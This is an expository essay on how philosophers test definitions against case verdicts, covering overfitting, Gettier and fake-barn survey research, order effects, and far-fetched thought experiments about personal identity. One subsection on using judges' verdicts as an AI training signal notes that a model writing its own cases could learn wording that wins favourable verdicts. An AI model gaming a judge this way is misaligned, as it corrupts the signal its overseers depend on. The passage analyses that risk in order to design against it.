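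One of his heuristics is that small changes don't matter. In one story, Mary is in London when a man whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Readers conclude that she slapped him in London, though the story doesn't quite state this. They are nearly always right to assume that one step won't take a person out of London. But the same rule implies that one more hair never stops a bald man being bald. Applying it 100,000 times, starting from a man with no hair, leads to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Almost everyone accepts each step and rejects the conclusion, so by ordinary logic at least one of these widely shared verdicts is false. Thinking harder about each step may not help, because people may just apply the same rule more carefully.

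Even a low error rate causes trouble when philosophers try to fit a theory to many cases at once. If the verdicts on forty standard cases each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all forty are right is only about 13%. A definition that fits all forty therefore probably fits at least one mistaken verdict.

Scientists call this overfitting. Suppose that y equals x, but someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 0, 1, 3 and 3, so the third value is wrong. A cubic equation can pass through all four points exactly, but it predicts −2 at x = 4, where the right answer is 4. The best straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 4.5. It also misses the mistaken point by the most, which gives the researcher a reason to suspect that measurement.

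Williamson thinks that philosophers trying to define knowledge have been overfitting their definitions to verdicts about particular cases. When a definition includes too much, they add a further condition with "and". When it excludes too much, they add an alternative with "or". The new version fails on the next case, and they revise it again. According to Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, professional incentives have rewarded this. He recommends simpler theories that fit the verdicts less closely.

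The philosopher Daniel Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, gives an example of how a theory can lose predictions when it is made more flexible. A common model of belief treats people as knowing all the logical consequences of what they know. It implies that people who learn that a die has landed on a prime number will no longer bet on 4. Real people make mistakes about primes, and the model can allow for this by adding a possibility in which 4 is prime, but then it no longer predicts how they will bet. Greco also mentions the objection that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters and still predict well. Williamson answers, roughly, that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction.

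Williamson still doesn't defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Anyone who blames a heuristic for the verdict that Smith doesn't know, he says, has to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces that verdict. They also have to explain why "know" would still mean justified true belief rather than whatever the heuristic tracks. He knows of no promising attempt. He conjectures that overfitting hasn't made philosophers reject correct definitions of words like "know" and "cause", because there were none to reject. If he is right, the counterexamples did refute the definitions, and the mistake was to keep repairing them.

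Critics are less happy when Williamson himself rejects verdicts. In the comments on *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader accepted that speakers make slips, which others can recognise as departures from competent use. But the reader argued that when competent speakers all use a word in the same stable way, a theory of its meaning has to explain that pattern and can't dismiss it as a mistake. That seems a strong reply about language, but the reader was less sure that it applies to metaphysics.

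Another commenter asked why anyone has to choose the best theory available. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but has never heard of any other geometry can suspend judgment. Likewise, someone can reject a definition without having a better one, and needn't keep a simple definition just because its rivals are worse. Restall (2025), in *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, argues that some of Williamson's most surprising conclusions, such as that we know all necessary truths, come from an idiosyncratic view of logic and meaning. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, addresses the question of why simplicity should count in philosophy at all.

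### How much one verdict should count

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us put these considerations together. Let *p* be the probability that a definition is correct before anyone considers the case. Let *e* be the error rate, meaning the chance that people give a verdict against the definition even though it is correct. Suppose that if the definition is wrong, people give a contrary verdict 80% of the time. (It isn't 100% because a wrong definition can still be right about this case.) After a contrary verdict, the probability that the definition is correct is:

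*p* × *e* / (*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × 0.8)

With *p* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The table gives this result and two others.

| Probability before | Error rate | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |

The numbers are made up, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Weatherson's case for simple theories is a reason to start with a higher probability that the definition is correct, and someone who starts at 90% can still reasonably lean towards it after a fairly reliable verdict against it. Williamson's heuristics are a reason to raise the error rate. Grice's explanation of the head-scratching case is an extreme example. If people would find "voluntary" odd there just as often whether or not the definition is correct, the error rate is also 80%, and the verdict doesn't change the probability.

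A second counterexample lowers the 53% in the last row to about 12% if its verdict is independent of the first. But if both verdicts come from the same heuristic, the second may add almost nothing. Ten variations on Gettier's story are therefore much weaker evidence than ten unrelated cases, even if everyone gives the same verdict on all of them.

### Whether philosophers mostly agree on refutations

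David Lewis wrote that philosophical theories are never conclusively refuted, but added that Gödel and Gettier may have done it. Mizrahi quotes this, along with Scott Soames's statement that Saul Kripke refuted certain theories about proper names. According to those theories, a name refers to whoever fits the description people associate with it. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had really proved the theorem Gödel is famous for. He said that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt.

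These examples are impressive, but they are not all of the same kind, since Gödel had a mathematical proof and didn't rely on anyone's judgment about a story. Philosophers also agree on many positive claims, such as that nobody can know a falsehood. It is more plausible that refutations make up most of what they agree on about definitions.

Even there, counterexamples may be only part of the reason people reject a definition. If ten incompatible definitions were equally likely and one of them had to be right, a reader should be 90% sure that any given one is wrong before hearing any counterexamples. People can also reject the same definition for different reasons. Williamson rejects the definition of knowledge as justified true belief partly because of Gettier's cases, but also because of his own formal models, and because people readily say that animals and small children know things, while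 it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified.

Philosophers don't all agree about Gettier cases either. Mizrahi cites Alan Musgrave as rejecting the usual verdict outright. But Mizrahi says that even those who dispute what the cases show accept that they would refute the definition if they were genuine counterexamples.

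## Whether people agree about philosophical cases

It is hard to measure how often verdicts about philosophical cases are mistaken, because nobody has a list of right answers to compare them with. Disagreement is easier to measure, and it can reveal mistakes, because if two people mean the same thing by "know" and disagree about whether Smith knows, one of them is wrong. Since about 2000, philosophers who call their work experimental philosophy have run surveys to find out how often people disagree.

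### Bob and the stolen Buick

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that Rutgers University students gave different verdicts on a Gettier case depending on their ethnic background. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Of 66 students with European ancestry, 49 (74%) said that he only believes it, which is the usual answer among philosophers. Only 10 of 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of 23 students with family from the Indian subcontinent (39%) gave that answer.

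The researchers had predicted the East Asian result because psychologists had found that East Asians rely more than Westerners on overall similarity when they classify things, and Bob is in most ways similar to someone who knows. The researchers had no prediction about South Asians, and analysed those answers only after seeing the first result. They also compared people by education. In one story, Jim believes on good evidence that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer, but tobacco companies could have faked such evidence. Twelve of 24 people who had never been to college said that Jim knows this, compared with 6 of 35 who had. The researchers suggested that philosophers who appeal to "our" verdicts may be describing only their own social group.

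These results influenced philosophers for years, but they came from very few people, and most of the results have not held up. Kim and Yuan repeated the Buick experiment in 2015 and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists their study as a failed replication. One difference did reappear in a later study, in the case of a man at the zoo who sees a zebra but couldn't have distinguished it from a cleverly painted mule. In the original data, half the South Asian students said he knows it is a zebra, compared with 31% of the Western students.

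The students in 2001 had all answered in English. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested Stich's earlier result by surveying people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife hasn't come home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. They surveyed 521 people and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who had misread a story or thought that one of the beliefs was unjustified. The second exclusion makes sense, because a reader who thinks Paul's belief is unjustified can deny that he knows without disagreeing with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

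Each person answered a simple question about whether Paul knew, and a more pointed one about whether he knew or only felt as if he did. On the pointed question, between 65% and 95% of people in each of the four countries denied knowledge, both for this story and for another Gettier case. On the simple question, most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese still denied it, but only about a third of the Bengali speakers in the Indian sample did. Machery and colleagues suspect that the difference is linguistic, because the usual Bengali translation of "know" can also mean "believe".

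### How the question changes the answer

The same problem appeared in a much larger survey. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues gave the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analysed the answers of 2,230. At 23 of the 24 sites, majorities of roughly 70% to 90% denied that Paul knew when asked the pointed question. One of these 23 sites was among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

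People didn't agree in this way on the simple question. At five sites, including those in France and Italy, a majority said Paul knew, while at six, including those in Britain, Brazil and China, a majority said he didn't. At the other thirteen, the answers didn't differ reliably from an even split. The same people answered both questions, so many of the French participants said Paul knew his wife was in hospital and then, a few questions later, that he only thought he knew.

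One explanation is that people telling a story from someone's point of view sometimes use "know" to mean being certain, as in the remark about the unsinkable ship. To answer the pointed question, people have to separate this sense from the other one. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, discussing an earlier version of the method, suggested instead that such questions might push people towards denying knowledge. The four-country study gives some evidence against this. Its participants also answered the pointed question about a man looking at a red table in good light, and were far more willing to say that he knew. The question therefore doesn't make people deny knowledge in every case, though it could still influence someone who is undecided.

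Starmans and Friedman found in 2012 that ordinary people credit the person with knowledge in many Gettier cases, but not when the person's evidence had only ever seemed to be about the relevant fact. The hospital's answer to Paul is evidence of this kind, since it was about a stranger. Bob's evidence was different, because Jill really had been driving a Buick. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this distinction in three experiments in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*. They found some support for it, but not all of their results fit an effect that is the same in the United States and India. So even if most people accept that some justified true beliefs aren't knowledge, they may disagree about which ones.

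### Fake barns

In 1976 Alvin Goldman published the best-known case on which people disagree. A man driving through the country sees a barn and believes it is one. He is right, but he happens to be looking at the only real barn in an area full of façades that look identical from the road. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Unlike Smith, he hasn't reasoned from anything false.

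Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave a version of the fake-barn case to 234 people in New Jersey and New York. In their story, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a district, and the townspeople have put up façades for the tourists. Gerald points out a cow to his son, then a real house. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), people gave Gerald an average of about 5.1 for the cow and 4.3 for the house. They hesitated a little more over the house, but mostly they thought he knew. Whether Gerald had already driven past many façades or none made no reliable difference.

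People over 30 gave Gerald lower scores for the house than younger people did. But according to *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, later studies that looked for this age effect in similar stories didn't find it.

Even philosophers may not share the standard verdict that the person in a fake-barn case doesn't know. Epistemologists also tended to say that the person knows when researchers gave them cases of this kind. Colaço and colleagues remarked that they knew of no study showing that most philosophers accept the verdict, although textbooks had used it for decades.

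The largest experiment on cases like this was a replication of a 2015 study by John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw. They told people about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal even though nearly all the animals around it belong to another species that looks almost the same. They found no reliable difference between verdicts on this story and on a version that never mentioned the other species, but the comparison involved only 98 people. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with 4,826 people in 19 countries and regions. They added the story about Gerald and one about Emma, who picks out a real diamond among fakes. Each person read all three stories, each in a different one of three versions. The table shows how many said that the character knew.

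| Story | No fakes mentioned | Real thing among fakes | Fake mistaken for the real thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's animal | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald's building | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma's diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |

In every story, fewer people said the character had knowledge when there were fakes nearby. In Darrel's story, the drop was about as large as in the original experiment, which had too few participants to distinguish it from chance. Hall and colleagues reported this as evidence that ordinary people respond to the kind of luck in Gettier cases.

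It is much weaker evidence that these stories are counterexamples. A story is a counterexample only if the character lacks knowledge, and the fact that people hesitate more than they did over the plain version isn't enough to show that. Most people said that Darrel knew, and they were evenly divided about Gerald. Most denied that Emma knew, but 65% also denied it when the story mentioned no fakes, presumably because they doubted that anyone can recognise a diamond by looking.

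The results hardly varied between sites, so the split over Gerald is among people in the same place, not between cultures. But each participant read each story only once, so we can't tell whether the population contains two groups with firm and opposite opinions, or many people who might answer differently if asked again. The researchers found no sign that some participants were generally more willing than others to say that someone "knows" something. That is some evidence against two groups with different standards, though it is limited because each person gave only three answers.

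The study also shows that readers can easily misunderstand a short story. Each story came with a question about what had actually happened, such as which animal Darrel was looking at. Of the 9,440 participants, the researchers excluded the 46% who got at least one of the three questions wrong or left it blank.

### Order effects and experts

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel, whom Stich quotes, distinguishes disagreement between people from instability within one person. The usual evidence for instability is that people's verdicts depend on what they read first.

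*The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg 2008) used a story about Charles, whose brain has been rewired by a falling rock so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he has no idea of this. He comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. People who read this story first rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature at 2.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.4 among people who had just read about a chemist who clearly knew something, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a man's lucky guess at a coin toss. Readers seemed to be judging Charles by comparison with the person in the previous story.

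The order effect has mostly failed to replicate. In a repetition with 1,626 people, the average rating was 3.6 when the story came alone and 3.5 when it came after either of the other stories. In another experiment, 740 people answered a yes-or-no question. About 39% said that Charles knew when they read only his story, 41% when they read it after the chemist story, and 57% after the lucky-guess story. The lucky guess raised the figure, as predicted, but the chemist didn't lower it. Earlier work had also suggested that a fake-barn story lowered the figure to 26%, but here it was 52%. People who judge cases professionally might still want to vary the order in which they read them, but these experiments don't show that verdicts about knowledge generally depend on order.

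The evidence from ethics is more troubling because it comes from professionals. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers about two ways of saving several people from a runaway trolley: turning it onto a side track, where it would kill one person, and pushing a man in front of it. Of the philosophers who read about the side track first, 54% rated the two acts as equivalent, and those who read about pushing first were more likely to do so. The philosophers were later asked about the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect, and so gives a reason to distinguish the acts. In the group that read about the side track first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, a higher share than in the other group. It seems that the order changed their verdicts and that they then chose a principle to match.

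Philosophers with doctorates who specialised in ethics were affected at least as much as anyone else. This undermines the common reply that surveys of ordinary people don't matter because trained philosophers are more careful. Philosophers do seem to differ from other people in some ways, since Starmans and Friedman found large differences between philosophers and other academics on Gettier cases. But this could be because training teaches people to see what is really in a case, or because it only teaches them the accepted answer.

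Some evidence suggests that careful thinking matters, separately from philosophical training. At their 24 sites, Machery and colleagues also gave people three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for people who solved all three as for people who solved none. The researchers found no difference between men and women, despite earlier reports of one, but more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, the model would predict about 60% among the most conscientious. It is hard to see why conscientiousness should make people better or worse at judging knowledge, and the researchers argue that we ought to suspend judgment in such a case. That seems too strong when most people in both groups give the same answer.

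### The dispute between Knobe and his critics

Some of the early findings were wrong, but experimental philosophy has a fairly good record overall. A team led by the philosopher Florian Cova reran 40 of its studies and confirmed the results of about three quarters. A similar project in psychology had confirmed fewer than half of the 100 studies it reran. So the surveys usually measure something real, but what they find can be disagreement as well as agreement.

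The philosopher Joshua Knobe argued in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* that people's verdicts vary much less between demographic groups than philosophers had expected. He accepted that some differences were real, but thought it remarkable how often an effect found in one group also appeared in others. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (2020), he extended the claim to changes of situation, such as the order in which people see the cases.

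Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, called this seriously mistaken and said it rested on a misleading picture of the research. They listed 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that reported demographic differences. According to Downes, a writer who summarised the exchange online, Knobe replied that many of these studies were about personality or styles of thinking, which aren't demographic differences in the usual sense. In a longer answer, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he argued that even where the groups in these studies differ significantly, the same basic pattern appears in every group.

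Both sides could be right about the data. With a few thousand participants, a gap between 80% in one country and 70% in another is statistically significant, even though the majority gives the same answer in both. Stich and Machery's list also can't show how common differences are, because it leaves out studies that found none. But testing a definition against a counterexample requires a stable verdict on the case, and Knobe's kind of stability is only a stable pattern of differences between cases. In all three stories in Hall and colleagues' table, participants attribute knowledge most often when there are no fakes and least often when the character is wrong, yet the majority verdict on the middle version changes from one story to the next.

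Different groups do give different verdicts on some cases. The clearest example is Kripke's story in which Schmidt secretly proved Gödel's theorem. Machery and colleagues, who otherwise found much agreement, describe the evidence of cultural variation on this case as robust. That is awkward for philosophers who regard Kripke's case as one of the few conclusive refutations in their subject.

Knobe also points out on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that even stable verdicts can contradict one another. Suppose that two people behave in exactly the same way, but only one of them causes harm. Many of us think that the one who causes harm deserves a lot of blame and the other deserves little. We also think that luck about the outcome can't affect how much blame someone deserves. A person may give all three verdicts every time, but they can't all be true. Any consistent theory of blame therefore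 conflicts with at least one of them, and a judge who trusted them all would reject even the correct theory.

### What this means for a training signal

If a judge's verdicts set the reward for an AI model, disagreement and instability cause different problems. Disagreement is manageable where there is a clear majority. If 70% of people would deny that Paul knows, a panel of nine independent people will reach that verdict by majority vote about 90% of the time. Adding votes doesn't help where people are evenly divided, as they are about Gerald, but a small survey can identify such cases so that nobody uses them. A panel drawn from one group may still miss a disagreement with another group, as a panel of Americans might with Kripke's story.

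Some instability is equally harmless, because errors tend to cancel out when people's attention wanders at random. But a change of wording can push nearly everyone in the same direction, and then adding more judges only makes the panel more confident of the answer the wording favours. This seems the greater threat to a training signal. At some of Machery and colleagues' sites, switching between two reasonable questions reversed the majority verdict, a larger effect than most of the cultural differences philosophers have argued about. A model that writes its own cases also chooses much of the wording, so training could reward it for finding phrases that produce a favourable verdict. Order effects are easier to deal with, because each judge can see one case at a time.

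The Gettier cases that have held up best are those in which someone, like Paul, reasons from a falsehood to a conclusion that is true by luck. They are good enough to use as checks if the question separates knowing from feeling sure. Fake barns and Charles's thermometer brain are not good enough, and Kripke's story is only if the judges come from several cultures. For pairs of moral cases, it would be safer to show the two cases to different people. People won't agree unanimously on even the easiest cases. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, 18% of answers credited a character with knowledge when the character's belief was false, even though the people answering had passed all three comprehension questions.

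## Whether far-fetched cases count as evidence

Unlike the story about Paul's wife and the two hospitals, many counterexamples could not happen in real life. Philosophers have tested definitions on people who split in two and on travellers copied to Mars, and some of their colleagues think verdicts on such cases are very weak evidence.

Philosophers turn to far-fetched cases because they run out of ordinary ones. Someone who proposes a definition has usually checked it against familiar examples, so a counterexample has to be a case they didn't think of. After each repair to the definition, the cases they have overlooked tend to be further from everyday life.

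Sometimes ordinary cases can't show which of two theories is right. Philosophers who study personal identity disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. One theory says that you survive as long as enough of your brain does, and another says that you survive as long as your memories, intentions and character continue. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observes that people who hold these theories agree about the lives of actual people and would disagree only if something like teletransportation became available. In his story, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in your body while destroying it, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers your life and even has the cut you got while shaving this morning, but your brain has been destroyed.

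### What makes a case strange

People call a case far-fetched for several reasons, and not all of them weaken a verdict about it. Some cases are merely rare. In *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, Hawke and Schoonen (2020) imagine that Sam and Blake both read in the *New York Times* that Clinton lost the election, and by coincidence read the same copy in a doctor's waiting room. This is unlikely, but nobody would hesitate to say that they both know Clinton lost. Almost any event is improbable if described in enough detail, so people who couldn't judge improbable events could judge very little.

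Other cases are physically impossible. Suppose someone says that making a promise always requires an outward sign, such as a word, a nod or a signature. A telepath who silently promised another telepath to return a book would be a counterexample. Telepaths probably don't exist and never will, but it is easy to say that this one made a promise. Parfit calls a case "deeply impossible" if it breaks the laws of nature, and "merely technically impossible" if the only obstacle is what people are able to do. He thinks even deeply impossible cases can be useful, since Einstein learned something by asking what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light. But a physically impossible case can contain a hidden contradiction. Someone who tries to picture a solid iron bar floating on water ends up picturing something else, because iron is more than seven times as dense as water and a solid bar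 floats only if it is less dense.

A case can also be under-described, whether or not it is far-fetched. "A man walked out of a shop with a loaf of bread" is an ordinary case, but nobody can tell whether he stole the bread without knowing whether he paid.

### Universities that double in size

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes thought that the stories about personal identity were described in far too little detail. Readers of Gettier's story can fill its gaps with what is normally true of offices, but nobody knows what is normal in a world where people split like amoebas. In a passage from *Real People* (1988) that *Reconsidering a transplant* (Beck 2016) quotes, Wilkes asks how often people split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and how marriage would work. She adds that universities would be in difficulty if they doubled in size every few weeks.

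Wilkes held that a thought experiment should meet the same standards as a laboratory experiment, which changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. If readers have to invent a society for themselves, their verdicts may depend on that society rather than on the splitting. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) sets out the dilemma she ended with. Biology rules the case out in the world as we know it, and if we imagine it in some other world, we don't know enough about that world to say anything about it. She recommended studying puzzling real cases instead.

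Beck replies that the story doesn't need any of this, because one person can split once in a society like ours without changing the size of the universities. Beck also accuses Wilkes of asking what concept of a person people in the other world would have, when the point is to find out whether our own concept applies. The 2017 article defends Wilkes against this second charge on the grounds that she wanted readers to use their own concept and asked for background only so that a single factor would vary. That may be the better reading, but a single split in an otherwise normal society seems to give her what she asked for, and the objection about biology is harder to answer.

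### Judgment trained on ordinary life

Even when a story leaves nothing out, people may be badly equipped to judge it. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral intuitions are habits people acquire from their upbringing and past decisions. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) argues that these habits have to be fairly simple or nobody could learn them, and that they prepare people for new situations that resemble old ones in important ways. Drivers depend on similar habits, since nobody could drive while working out from scratch how to steer at each moment.

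Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is quite sure that he ought to lie to the guards, but he would feel guilty doing it, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. His guilt shows that he was well brought up, not that the lie is wrong. It would be circular to rely on such a habit of feeling to decide whether it suits a new situation. The argument also applies outside science fiction. In *Essays on bioethics*, Hare (1999) calls it "quite futile" to appeal to these intuitions about abortion.

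This is a serious objection to refuting a moral theory by describing a bizarre situation and reporting that the theory's advice feels wrong. It was also convenient for Hare, whose own method leads to utilitarianism, the usual target of such stories. The objection is weaker against counterexamples to definitions, because Hare made an exception for intuitions about language. Someone who couldn't decide whether lying to the guards was wrong could still be certain that it was a lie. Hare also had no objection to imagining things, since his own method requires people to imagine situations exactly like the real one in which they occupy someone else's position.

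Edouard Machery, who led some of the large surveys of verdicts, applies a similar argument to philosophy in general in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He thinks people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance in usual circumstances, but philosophical cases tend to be unusual and to separate features that normally occur together. In everyday life, a person with good reasons for a true belief has nearly always formed it in a reliable way, so people can judge whether someone knows something by looking for all these features together. That habit may mislead them when a story includes only some of the features. Irrelevant details of the story can also affect the verdict. Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know that it elicits reliable verdicts.

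Machery doesn't think philosophers could avoid the problem by choosing better examples. As LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains, competing theories agree about everyday cases, so philosophers need unusual ones to tell the theories apart, and people judge those cases badly. He needs this part of the argument because, as *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* points out, he trusts ordinary judgment and so has to explain why it should fail when philosophers use it.

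### Isolating one factor

Defenders of strange cases answer that experiments are meant to separate factors that normally occur together. Physicists drop a feather in a vacuum to find out whether air is what slows its fall, even though feathers in nature always fall through air. A person's brain and memories also normally stay together, so to find out which of them matters to identity, we have to imagine them separated.

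The comparison is a good one, but critics use it too. *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?* argues that many famous cases fail the standards of good experimental design. The two kinds of experiment also differ in an important way, because a physicist's expectations don't affect how fast a feather falls, while the result of a thought experiment comes from the reader's judgment. If that judgment works only in familiar conditions, controlling the conditions more carefully won't make it work in far-fetched ones.

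Jonathan Dancy raised another difficulty. Even if the verdict on an imaginary case is right, a feature that matters in one way there may matter differently in a real case. Someone's pleasure, for example, usually counts in favour of an act, but perhaps not if it is pleasure in another person's pain. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, he argues that trying to extract principles from imaginary cases and apply them to real ones is hopeless. According to *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, he thinks such cases can yield only "reminders".

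Dancy's argument is a problem for people who use strange cases to support a principle. It doesn't protect a principle that allows no exceptions, because one imagined counterexample refutes such a principle, whether or not the case tells us anything about real life. So the answer to the question in the title of Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* may depend on whether someone is defending a principle or attacking it. Beck thinks a story can refute a theory of identity but hardly supports one, since the story also fits every rival theory that gives the same verdict.

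Parfit's strange cases are the most famous. He used them to find out what people believe about their own survival, and went on to argue that many of those beliefs are false. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't require people's verdicts to be correct, as a counterexample does. W. V. Quine had complained that our past needs haven't given our words enough meaning to settle science fiction cases. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, answered that most people react strongly to teletransportation, and that their reactions reveal beliefs about themselves, not about words. But Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, conceded that if we imagine away the natural facts that a concept presupposes, the concept may fail to apply.

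### A stopped clock and a divided brain

Russell's stopped clock is an ordinary case that we can compare with a remote one. If a woman reads the time from the clock at four o'clock, when it happens to be right, the standard verdict is that she doesn't know the time.

An everyday setting doesn't guarantee that people will agree about a case. Something like the stopped-clock case has probably happened to many people, but in a survey that Hawke and Schoonen discuss, 63% gave the standard verdict on it, compared with 85% for the hospital story.

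Hawke and Schoonen defend the verdict on the hospital story by judging each part of the story separately. We can do the same with the clock. If we leave out the actual time, the woman can't learn the time from the stopped clock, because a stopped clock carries no information about it. Adding that it is four o'clock makes her belief true, but it doesn't make the clock any more informative. Both judgments are easy and familiar, so Machery's worry about separating features seems to have little force here.

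For the remote case, take the definition that a later person is you if and only if your memories, intentions and character continue in that person. In a story that Parfit calls My Division, a man is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body, and both of the people who wake up remember his life and have his character. Call them Left and Right. The argument against the definition is short:

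- By the definition, Left is the original man, and so is Right.
- If Left and Right are both the original man, Left is Right.
- But Left and Right are two different people.

Parfit illustrates the last step by supposing that they live far apart, change with age, and play tennis years later without recognising each other. It would be absurd to say that one man is playing tennis with himself.

The case is bizarre, but the argument requires only the judgment that two tennis players with separate bodies and separate minds are two people, and the rest follows logically. Readers are baffled by the question of which player is the original man, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

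The case is harder to judge once someone repairs the definition. Parfit's repair adds that nobody else may continue your mental life in the same way, so neither Left nor Right is the original man. But the man would have survived if only one half of the transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that dividing would not be as bad as dying, and that identity isn't what matters in survival. No one has ever faced this prospect, so Hare and Machery give us reason to distrust judgments about it.

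Wilkes's objection about biology also remains. Parfit accepts that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower part of the brain without damaging it. But he regards this as a technical obstacle, because the strangest element of the story has already happened. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that psychologists then ran, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, with a written question on each half about which colour is there. The patient writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other.

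Wilkes could still say that a creature whose whole brain divides cleanly isn't a human being. That may be true, but the definition was about persons, so anyone who gives this answer has to restrict the definition to human beings or explain why nothing else could be a person.

Hawke and Schoonen distinguish doubts about whether a remote case is possible from doubts about whether people can judge it. My Division, when used against the original definition, is open mainly to doubts about possibility. Stopped clocks plainly exist, so the stopped clock case is open only to doubts about whether people can judge it.

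### Which definitions a strange case can refute

According to Beck, several theories of personal identity, including the theory that a person can't survive without the same body, are meant to hold in every possible case. Defenders of these theories can't dismiss a counterexample just because it will never happen.

A better defence is that nobody can judge the counterexample reliably. But if people can't judge remote cases, the definition's supporters can't use verdicts to show that it gets those cases right either. Hawke and Schoonen tentatively suggest that philosophers may have to give up some ambitious claims about what is necessary, while continuing to rely on verdicts about everyday cases. A definition of knowledge that covers only the situations people actually encounter would still be worth having.

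Strange cases don't count against other definitions. A passport office can treat matching fingerprints as proof that someone is the same person, and My Division doesn't show that this is a bad rule. The office could change the rule if surgeons began dividing people. The same can be true of rules of conduct. In the ticking-bomb story, a prisoner knows where a bomb is, and only torture will make him say so in time. *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012) argues that the story has no force as a counterexample to policies against torture. That seems right, because a policy has to work for real interrogators, who can't be sure that they have the right prisoner or that he will tell the truth. The story does count against the claim that torture is wrong in every possible situation, at least for readers who think it would be right in this one.

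It helps to state what a definition is meant to cover before anyone looks for counterexamples, especially if a refuter earns a reward for each one. For example, if a lawyer defines a promise for the purposes of contract law, a case about telepaths shouldn't count against the definition.

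## What surviving counterexamples does and does not show

A definition with a stated scope may still be wrong after capable people have looked for a counterexample and found none, because they may have missed one. It may also be right about every possible case without explaining the concept at all. Since 1963, philosophers trying to define knowledge have run into both problems.

### Repairs that lasted for a while

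Michael Clark published one of the earliest repairs within six months of Gettier's paper. According to Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Clark required all of a person's grounds for a belief to be true, and the grounds for those grounds as well. Warfield's case of the 100 handouts suggests that this requirement excludes some knowledge, and it also seems to admit some beliefs that are true only by luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees a robot in a field that nobody could distinguish from a dog by sight, and a real dog happens to be standing a few feet away, out of view. James believes correctly that there is a dog in the field, and he seems to have relied only on his eyes, without inferring this from a falsehood. A defender of Clark could reply that James did infer it, from the false belief that the thing in front of him was a dog.

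Goldman thought that Gettier's Smith lacked knowledge because the fact that made his belief true had nothing to do with his believing it. He proposed that a person knows an empirical fact only if the right kind of causal chain connects the fact to the belief. Suppose a woman finds old lava in the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain once erupted. If the lava came from the eruption, she knows. But if somebody cleared that lava away, and a century later a hoaxer who had never heard of the eruption put other lava there, she doesn't know. Her conclusion is still true and her evidence looks just as good, but the eruption did not cause her belief.

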